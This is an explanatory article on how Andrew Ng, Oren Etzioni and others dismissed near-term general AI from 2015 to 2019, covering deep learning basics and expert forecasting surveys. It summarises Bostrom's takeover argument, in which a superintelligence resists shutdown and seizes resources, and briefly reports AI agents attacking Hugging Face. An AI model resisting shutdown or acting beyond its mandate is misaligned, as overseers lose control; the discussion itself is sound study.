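# Machine learning leaders who dismissed near-term general AI, 2015 to 2019

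## Human-level AI as it was discussed in the deep learning years

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The idea is as old as the field of AI itself, and disappointed hopes for it have more than once contributed to funding cuts. It returned to public attention after 2012, when a technique called deep learning began producing results that made the news. Between 2015 and 2019, many of the best-known people in machine learning and robotics responded by telling the public that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, or that fear of it was premature. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain project and later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. How well such statements have held up depends a good deal on what each speaker meant by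 "human-level" and which of several claims they were denying.

### How a deep network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or a zero if it is not. Each later layer does the same with the numbers it receives, until the last layer produces scores, such as one for "dog" and one for "wolf". A deep network has many such layers. In a review article for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers behind the technique's revival, compare the weights to knobs and say a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them.

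The computer sets the network's weights automatically. In supervised learning, the most common method, people first collect examples labeled with the correct answer, such as photographs of houses, cars and pets. The computer runs a photograph through the network and compares the scores with the label to calculate an error. It then calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

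A network with a single weight shows how training works. If the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3, the network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which here is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. The error changes with the weight at a rate of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. Raising the weight by a tenth of the rate's size, to 0.9, changes the output to 1.8 and the error to 0.72. Training repeats this over many examples until the average error stops falling. The only extra difficulty in a network of many layers is finding the rate for weights far from the output, which backpropagation does by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the last layer. Researchers then test the network on examples that were not in the training data, because it might have only memorised the ones it was trained on.

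In an image network, the first layer typically learns to detect edges at particular places and angles, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects. Engineers used to design such detectors by hand, which took considerable expertise for each new problem. The key aspect of deep learning, according to LeCun and colleagues, is that engineers no longer have to do this work. They expected many more successes because a method that needs so little design by hand can use more data and faster computers as they become available.

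Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the correct answers. The program acts, for instance in a game, and receives a reward such as points or a win. Training then makes the choices that led to the reward more likely. This suits problems where the right move is unknown but the result is easy to judge. "Deep Learning," a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, described the combination of reinforcement learning with deep networks as still in its infancy, though such systems had already learned to play many different video games.

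### Pictures, Go and translation

From 2010 an annual contest, the ImageNet challenge, gave every team the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and scored every entry on the same unseen pictures. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning figure was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million weights, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Its error was 16.4% (15.3% for a version with extra training pictures). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls that year a turning point. By 2015 the winning error was 3.57%, against about 5% for a trained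 person on the same task. Some people called this "super-human" vision, a fair description of how well the programs chose among 1,000 fixed labels but of little else.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its networks had trained first on records of human games (supervised learning) and then on games against versions of themselves (reinforcement learning). That September, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) described a deep network that made roughly 60% fewer errors than the company's previous system on several popular language pairs, as judged by human raters in side-by-side comparisons. The team reported that on some test sets the network came close to average bilingual human translators.

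Programmers had long written quite different programs for vision, board games and translation. Now one general method worked on all of them, and people outside the field asked how far it would go. Specialists answered that although the method might be general, each finished system was not. AlphaGo, for example, could not translate a sentence. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) noted that most researchers worked on specialised tasks such as Go or reading mammograms, and only a small community studied general intelligence. Walsh conjectured that experts outside that community would be more cautious in their forecasts.

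### Three terms, and what they do to a date

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most loosely defined of the terms in use. It usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, but speakers differ on whether that includes physical work and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

Surveys have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for very different levels of ability. One earlier survey defined it as a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wanted to capture the popular notion of "general AI" and chose a much harder standard, under which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

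The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A machine could meet either definition of high-level machine intelligence without being superintelligent.

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which had responses from 352 machine learning researchers, forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. Most respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so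 machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation.

The same gap appeared in later rounds of the survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know the cause. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering may have shifted people's expectations. Another possibility they raise is that some respondents took "automation" to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Whatever the cause, people who answer "about fifty years" may hold the same view of the technology as those who answer "more than a century".

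### What the leaders were answering

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued that a machine far more capable than people would pursue whatever final goal its makers had given it. For nearly any goal, it helps to stay switched on, keep the goal unchanged and acquire resources, so the machine would tend to do these things without being asked. A superintelligence set only to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the planet into computing equipment. It would resist attempts to stop it, so its makers would have to solve the problem of control before they switched it on. Bostrom did not say when human-level machines would arrive, allowing that it might be within years, later in the century or only in future centuries.

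Most people heard the argument from celebrities. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an MIT symposium that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). The following month both men, with dozens of AI experts, signed a much milder open letter that praised the likely benefits of AI and called for research on avoiding its pitfalls.

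Working researchers found the coverage exasperating. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* collects some early replies, none of which contains a date. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the popular picture confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a smart computer need not have goals or a will of its own. Michael Littman of Brown University thought that failures of trading algorithms and power grids deserved attention, but not computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us." Ng said that few of the people he talked to believed the field was on a path to sentience. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, said that most of the people who asked him about a machine reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards were not AI researchers.

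These replies are stronger against the newspaper version of Bostrom's argument than against his book. His argument requires only a machine that plans effectively towards a goal, not one that is conscious or has feelings. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the control problem, made this correction in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He expected the harm to come as a side effect of a machine using all available resources to pursue its goals. Etzioni's point does apply to the book, since a system that only answers questions and never acts would be much less dangerous. But people can choose to build systems that act, and his objection holds only if they don't.

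### Three claims that sound like one

Three claims tend to appear together in the statements that followed, from 2015 to 2019: that general AI is far off, that deep learning cannot reach it, and that worry about it is premature. A speaker may well believe all three, but none implies another, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

In the same article, Muehlhauser says that he and Bostrom both expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted work on the risk to begin at once. They thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. On this view, people should compare the time until the machine arrives with the time they need to prepare, and fifty years is not long if preparation takes forty. Uncertainty about the date also matters, because the researchers who in 2016 gave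 high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years also gave it a 10% chance within nine.

Worry could be premature even if general AI were close. Someone might expect it in twenty years and still think that useful safety research has to wait until engineers have something like the finished system to study. That is a claim about how safety research works, and no forecast of arrival settles it. (Etzioni's objection is different again. If intelligent machines will have no goals of their own, the worry is mistaken at any date.)

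Whether deep learning can lead to human-level AI is also a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. If deep learning cannot get there, some other method might, soon or in two hundred years. If it can, it might still need far more computing power than anyone will be able to afford for a long time. The answer also depends on what counts as deep learning. LeCun and colleagues end their review by saying that AI needs new paradigms for reasoning, but the paradigm they have in mind would replace rules and symbols with operations on large vectors, and so would itself be a neural network. Other critics of the period wanted to bring symbols back, so both camps could say that current deep learning was not enough while proposing opposite remedies.

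Speakers commonly reasoned that human-level AI was far off because current systems had some weakness, and that this was a reason not to worry. Each step depends on an assumption they seldom stated. The first assumes that nobody will soon remove the weakness or find a way around it, and the second assumes that preparation is quick or can wait.

### What makes a forecast gradable

To be judged right or wrong, a forecast needs a date, an observable event, and a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. "General AI will not come for a very long time" has none of these. If general AI came in 2035, a person who had said this in 2015 could reply that twenty years is a very long time. People use such phrases loosely. In 2014 Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that the world was a long way from full artificial intelligence and that he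 expected it within the next few decades.

"Not before 2030" is a much better forecast because it can turn out to be wrong, but that is only a third of what a forecast needs. Without an agreed definition of the event, two people in 2029 could look at the same system and disagree about whether it was general AI, and so about whether the forecast had failed. If the event happens in 2027, the forecast is proved wrong that day, but it can't be proved right until 2030 begins. "Not before 2100" can in principle be graded the same way, but it is useless to anyone who has to decide something now.

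The ImageNet contest allowed forecasts that were easy to grade. No one could have argued over whether a program got below 5% top-5 error on the contest's test set by the end of 2015, but that forecast would have been only about labelling photographs. A forecast that computers will see as well as people is closer to what anyone cares about, but no one could have graded it. This trade-off is acute for general AI, because the more exact the test a forecaster names, the easier it is to say, when a machine passes, that the test was never really about general intelligence.

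Respondents to the 2016 survey also dated narrower milestones, including translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. These forecasts have years and fairly definite events, but they are still hard to check. Respondents were asked when each task would become feasible. In the 2023 round, reported by Grace and colleagues, this meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to, so if no laboratory tries, nobody can observe the answer. Each year also marks a 50% chance, so one late milestone does not show that the forecast was bad. If the forecasts were good as a set, about half of the 32 milestones should have arrived by their stated years, though even this is a rough check because tasks that depend on the same advance tend to be achieved around the same time.

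## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the comparison with Mars at least five times between February 2015 and March 2017. His wording varied slightly each time, and what he thought was remote changed from one occasion to the next. Besides his work at Google and Baidu, he had taught AI at Stanford and co-founded the online course company Coursera. Unlike Musk or Hawking, he made the technology for a living, and he reminded audiences of this.

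### The remark from 2015 to 2017

The earliest full version comes from Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the website Fusion that Siegel (2015) shared on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. The interviewer asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years if AI and computer speeds kept improving. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", which the interviewer noted did not answer the question. Ng said he did not work on evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, when people have colonised the planet, but nobody could work on it productively now. He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that he did not know. He did not estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

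Ng's evidence was machine translation. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in a very different way. His point about quality was out of date 19 months later, when Google's new system came close to average bilingual translators on some test sets. His point about the amount of text still holds, since today's language models train on far more than anyone could read. But a program that learns inefficiently can become very capable if it is given enough text, so the observation was weak evidence about when general AI would arrive.

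Ng used the comparison again in March 2015 at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia. A later blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), gives his 2015 wording, which begins with a "big difference between intelligence and sentience" and allows for a race of killer robots in the far future. In early 2016 he compared worrying about "AI evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and pointed out that nobody had even landed there yet. He made this comparison in an answer on the website Quora, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He complained that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

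On 9 March 2016, Andrew Ng told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one. A year later, he used the phrase "evil AI killer robots" in a talk at Stanford's business school (Lynch, 2017). He said he saw no clear path to sentient AI, and that if it came it might take hundreds or thousands of years.

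Killer robots, evil, sentience and superintelligence are different things. Evil implies malice, sentience is the capacity to feel, and a killer robot needs neither feelings nor much intelligence. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) quoted Ng's line as a reply to an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. It makes no sense to place such weapons centuries away, so Ng presumably had something else in mind. Of the four, Bostrom's argument needs only superintelligence, and Ng put no date on that in the Quora answer.

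Ng came closest to forecasting general AI in a Stanford News profile, *Stanford's Robot Makers*. There he distinguishes general from specialised intelligence, says that nearly all recent progress is in specialised tasks, and thinks it might be hundreds or thousands of years before AI has general intelligence. The "might" makes this hard to grade, but the long timescale does refer to general AI, which was the subject of the debate.

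### Jobs instead

Ng nearly always followed the Mars line by naming a worry that he thought people should have. In the Fusion interview he said that smart machines could displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data he expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income, a living wage that the government pays to everyone, but doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better. He returned to that idea at Stanford, where he asked for a safety net that would pay the unemployed to learn new skills. (Coursera sells courses, and in the Quora answer he openly hoped that they would be part of the solution.)

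By 2017, Ng was using the loss of jobs as an argument against fears of evil AI. He told a Stanford audience that talk of evil AI served to "whitewash" job displacement, and that Silicon Valley should admit the damage it would do. According to Juejin's *AI expert*, he told a Harvard Business Review event after leaving Baidu that he wished people would focus on jobs and stop being distracted by science fiction.

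Ng's argument that worrying about future AI distracts from job losses is reasonable when applied to newspapers and politicians, because attention is limited. It is less convincing when applied to research. A few dozen computer scientists working on how to control a future machine take very little from retraining programmes for truck drivers, which need government money and a different kind of expertise.

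### The comparison as an argument

People repeated Ng's Mars comparison because it is funny, but it also contains an argument. Its premises are that dangerous AI is centuries away, that nobody can do anything useful about it now, and that there will be time to deal with it when it is closer. The conclusion, that sensible people should work on something else, depends on all three.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called this "the techno-skeptic position", referring to how far off Ng thought general AI was. In the sentence, which the site Quotewise reproduces, he credits Ng with putting the position eloquently. Ng was sceptical only that AI would soon become general. He compared the technology to electricity and told the Stanford audience he could hardly think of an industry that it would leave unchanged.

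Ng based his view on the limits of supervised learning. In an interview with Fortune (2015) that September, he called it a narrow form of learning. People also learn by observing the world, which he thought computers could do only in a rudimentary way. In the Quora answer he added that labelled data limits how far supervised learning can go. This was a fair description of the field. But he also wrote there that everyone hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and that nobody could predict when it would come. In the spring of 2015 he had said that he didn't know what would happen even five years ahead. It is hard to see how he could also put the problem centuries away, since an unpredictable breakthrough might take three years or three hundred.

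The shortage of labels proved to be a short-lived obstacle, at least for text. A large language model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary writing. The text already contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label it. The transformer, the network design behind these models, came out in June 2017, three months after the article on the Stanford talk. Ng had been right about where to look for progress and had declined to guess when it would arrive. This does not prove that general AI is near, since labels may have been one obstacle among many. Ng's broader claim that he saw "no realistic path" to dangerous AI also did not rest on labels alone.

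Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the usual dismissals one by one in his talks. In the slides of Russell (2017), he answers "It'll never happen" with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against assuming anyone knows that a technology is centuries away. It is only one case, though, and plenty of experts have correctly said "not soon" without being cited in talks. Szilard's idea also took nine more years to become a working reactor.

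### Whether anyone could do useful work

Ng's most careful statement in 2015 was that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Some of the people most worried about AI accepted this. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 thread on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), one commenter thought, even after looking into the subject, that the statement was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive", but objected that Ng had skipped the question of whether unproductive work might still be worthwhile. Early work on a new problem is mostly unproductive, but productive work usually can't start without it.

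Another commenter objected to the analogy itself. Working on overpopulation on Mars really would be absurd, because several other things have to happen first, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted that working on AI risk is absurd. This seems right about the joke. Listeners laugh because they agree about Mars, and they carry that agreement over to AI without hearing an argument for it. The objection is weaker against the whole interview, where Ng gave separate reasons for thinking that AI was far from human abilities. But he never gave a reason why distance should make research useless, and mathematicians and physicists often work on things that have no application for decades.

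A third contributor to the thread noticed that critics were mixing several questions. Ng had rejected the claims that superintelligence is imminent and that the Hollywood picture of malevolent robots is accurate. The commenter did not know whether Ng thought a very intelligent machine could have just about any goal, including a harmful or pointless one. Ng's answer to that would have mattered more than his timeline, because if intelligence led to decent goals, there would be nothing to prepare for, whenever superintelligence arrived.

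Some people building AI did not think preparation was premature. The Fusion article quotes one of them, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

### Whether there will be time later

Blumenthal and colleagues quoted a version of the remark that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." This is surely true of Mars. A settlement of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, and the planet would still be nearly empty. Everyone could see the population rising, and the settlers could build, ration or leave long before overcrowding became serious.

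General AI may give much less warning than overpopulation on Mars would. Russell asked when people should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066, and when they should have started worrying about climate change. Both examples support Muehlhauser's point that a distant date does not by itself mean the work can wait. The asteroid is easier to plan for than AI because astronomers would know the date of impact and engineers could estimate how long it would take to build a way to deflect it. For AI, there is no agreed estimate of when it will arrive or how long the preparation would take.

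Russell also used a Mars analogy. In his version, people are already paying billions for the move to the planet, with "no plan for what to breathe" when they get there. Overpopulation is a problem that can arise after a colony has done very well for a long time, whereas people who arrive without air die at once, and no one would call it premature to think about air before the launch.

Which Mars comparison is better depends partly on whether anyone is trying to build general AI. In 2015 Ng could reasonably say that most of the industry was improving search engines, advertising and speech recognition, and that the billions spent on those were not being spent on general AI. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to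 Halt AI Race Grow*. He may be wrong that it is arriving, but companies like his are now clearly trying to build it.

The other question is whether people could correct mistakes after arrival. One participant in the LessWrong thread compared AI to fire, which burned some of its early users without leading anyone to conclude that mankind should stop using it until it was provably safe. Others replied that fire doesn't improve itself or reproduce without limit, and that people on a planet covered in dry forest would be right to take every precaution before striking a match. The first commenter thought this scenario purely hypothetical. People can fix problems later if failures stay small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious failure is also the last, as Bostrom feared, even if that failure is centuries away.

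### What Ng has said since

In 2023 many leaders of the field signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and war. "I have to admit, I don't get it," Ng wrote on Twitter that June, as Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. He accepted that AI brought bias, wrong answers, job displacement and concentration of power, but he could not see how it could lead to extinction. He promised to look into the question and asked his followers for their arguments. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that he dismissed the warnings before a US Senate forum the same year and again in September 2026.

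Ng's estimate of the time until general AI has since shortened, however. In February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he said that AGI was decades away and defined it as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can, such as learning to drive. At the start of the year, in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he had proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" for deciding whether anyone has built it. "Decades" is much sooner than "hundreds or thousands of years", though he has also allowed that it could take longer than decades. Overpopulation on Mars would be a poor comparison for something forty years away, especially if preparing for it takes several decades, as Muehlhauser expected.

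Ng no longer relies much on the argument that the danger is distant. In the Bloomberg television interview behind NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he spoke of a "wave of PR" and said that the industry had stoked such fears before, apparently to gain publicity and shape regulation. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he went further at a summit in New Delhi in October 2026, arguing that companies talk about wiping out humanity because it convinces investors that their technology is powerful, and because frightened regulators may block free models that compete with theirs.

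Companies do have these incentives, and the point about free models deserves lawmakers' attention. But a motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. That applies equally to Ng, who has founded AI businesses and has an interest in cheap models and light regulation. The motive also fits some of the speakers badly. Jacob Coxon, whose warning helped set off the September debate, had just resigned from Anthropic.

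The more substantial part of his present case is a comparison with aviation. Engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, he said in New Delhi, but they find problems, fix them and repeat, and they now control them pretty well. He described the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, as a similar set of "engineering problems to be solved". He agreed that important engineering work was needed to "corral" AI systems, whereas in 2015 he had not known how to work on the problem productively. He would no doubt say that corralling today's agents has nothing to do with preventing extinction, but people who fear extinction think it would start with losing control of agents, and much of the practical work is the same.

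Aviation is a better comparison than Mars because it describes a method that can be checked. The method has worked because even a terrible crash leaves investigators to find the cause and other aeroplanes to fix, so the disagreement is again about whether people will still be able to investigate and correct AI failures. Ng also told the summit that it makes no sense to "ascribe AI with a soul". This repeats the objection from sentience and does not address the worry that Geoffrey Hinton had restated a month earlier, that even without a bad actor, an AI might develop subgoals that lead it to get rid of people.

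Ng's view of job loss has changed the most. In 2017 he said the hype about evil AI was hiding the coming loss of jobs. By July 2025, in a talk summarised in The Hans India's *Andrew Ng*, he was calling claims of mass unemployment part of a "hype narrative" that had helped certain companies raise money. He may still expect AI to displace many workers, which is a weaker claim than mass unemployment. But in New Delhi he said businesses talk about both job loss and the end of the world because it is great publicity.

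## Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey and other surveys of AI researchers

Ng spoke only for himself, though his audiences could easily assume that most of his colleagues agreed with him. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed some of them. Bostrom had used earlier surveys of researchers in *Superintelligence* as evidence about when human-level machines might arrive, and Etzioni complained that these were the book's main source of data on the subject.

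### Eighty Fellows

In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

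Etzioni published the result that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 74 of the 80 Fellows thought superintelligence too remote to foresee, counting the 54 who chose more than 25 years and the 20 who chose never. He had not asked the Fellows about threats, so to reach his headline he also had to assume that people do not see a threat in something so remote.

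The Fellows were right not to pick the 10-year option. That period ended in March 2026, and very few researchers think that superintelligence has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which 5.9% of 103 AI researchers said superintelligence already exists.

Most Fellows chose "more than 25 years", a much less informative answer because it covers expected dates as far apart as 2045 and 2500. The question also asked for a date without a probability. A Fellow who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2041, and so hardly thought it was beyond the horizon, would still have ticked that box if a later date seemed more likely.

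### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell was one of the 54. He revealed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply he wrote for the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. Russell had been warning audiences about advanced AI, yet Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom could have given the same answer, since he had written that the surveys in his own book put too little probability on late dates.

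Most of Dafoe and Russell's reply is about the difference between when human-level AI might arrive and whether it is dangerous. Bostrom had not claimed that a breakthrough was near, and they pointed out, as Russell also did in his talks, that we shouldn't ignore climate change just because the threat is distant. They also noted that Bostrom had asked researchers about harm. In his survey of the 100 most cited people in AI, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity.

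That 15% combines two very different outcomes. The blog Slate Star Codex, which compared the surveys in 2017, gives the group's average answers as 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for an existential catastrophe. Even an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is high, which still counts against Etzioni's claim that few of the people who should know see AI as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell were less convincing about the 20 Fellows who answered "never". They suggested that Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. But expecting something to happen is weaker than thinking it inevitable, and a quarter of a distinguished group had said it would never happen. If those 20 were right, nobody would need to prepare for superintelligence. Their answers were the strongest evidence Etzioni had for his headline, and his article would have been better if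 he had asked them for their reasons.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the rest, he wrote, "time will tell". He did not defend treating 25 years as the limit of what people can foresee.

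### The survey of 352 authors

The much larger 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, shows that Etzioni's main finding was correct and unsurprising. Grace's team invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and the 352 who replied gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. Superintelligence would presumably come later, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which points to about 2090. Almost anyone with these views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, whether or not they were worried.

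The 2061 date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%, though people often quote it as the view of the typical researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. A few confident people can shift such an average considerably. If one respondent in ten is certain that the machines will arrive by 2035 and the other nine are certain that they won't, the average is a 10% chance by 2035, although nobody in the group believes that.

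Some respondents were practically certain that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Slate Star Codex reasonably concluded that AI researchers were "really unsure". The blog's author had often heard that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, which was false.

### How wording changes the answers

The largest effect of wording was the gap of more than 70 years between forecasts for the automation of every task and of every occupation. Before respondents answered about every occupation, they had estimated when particular jobs would be automated and named one that they thought would be among the last. Grace and colleagues also note that only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

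Thinking about a last job probably explains more of the gap than the instruction does. Few people's forecasts can depend so heavily on wars or depressions that one sentence about them moves the date by 70 years. It is much easier to imagine machines doing "every task" than to imagine them doing everything a surgeon does on a bad day. The ranking of jobs also fits this idea. Of the occupations on the list, respondents put their own, AI researcher, furthest away, at about 80 years. Slate Star Codex suggested that they knew in detail how hard their own work was and thought of other people's work only in outline. (They also put the automation of all jobs some 40 years after that of AI research, without a listed job to account for the difference.)

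A small change in question wording can halve the forecast time to a milestone. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. In the 2023 edition, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away based on the first group's answers and 17 years away based on the second's. The published figure of 24 years combines the two, so it depends partly on the team's decision to ask equal numbers of people each way.

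Survey results also depend on the definition used and the people asked. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among the most cited researchers. The easier definition must account for some of the difference from 2061. Müller and Bostrom also polled people at specialist conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI, and Slate Star Codex thought that these people expected such machines sooner. This agrees with Walsh's conjecture that mainstream researchers would be more cautious. Later polls are hard to compare with these. Another team repeated the Grace survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Martin Ford's poll for a 2018 book covered only a handful of well-known researchers.

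A statement such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2061" means little without the wording of the question. But if the wording stays the same, a change in the answers over time suggests that opinions have changed. Grace's team has asked almost identical questions in four editions of its survey.

### From 2016 to the edition published in 2026

| Survey taken in | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
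|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three editions come from Grace and colleagues, who put the 2016 date for every occupation two years earlier than the original paper did. The December 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth edition, which appeared in September 2026.

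The forecast date for machines that could do every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Respondents in 2016 put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and those in 2024 put it 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. The newest date, 2042, is about a year after the end of the 25 years that Etzioni had called unforeseeable.

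The forecast for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier. The gap between the forecasts for the two questions grew to 104 years in 2022 and fell to 56 in the latest edition. Respondents may find it easier to imagine every job being automated now that they use programs that do parts of many jobs, but the surveys cannot confirm this.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016. Fifteen had moved later and three earlier, even though later respondents expected general AI sooner. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had apparently been too optimistic about many particular tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the team kept tasks on the list after machines had arguably mastered them, and respondents who are asked how many years a task will take cannot easily answer that it has already been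 done.

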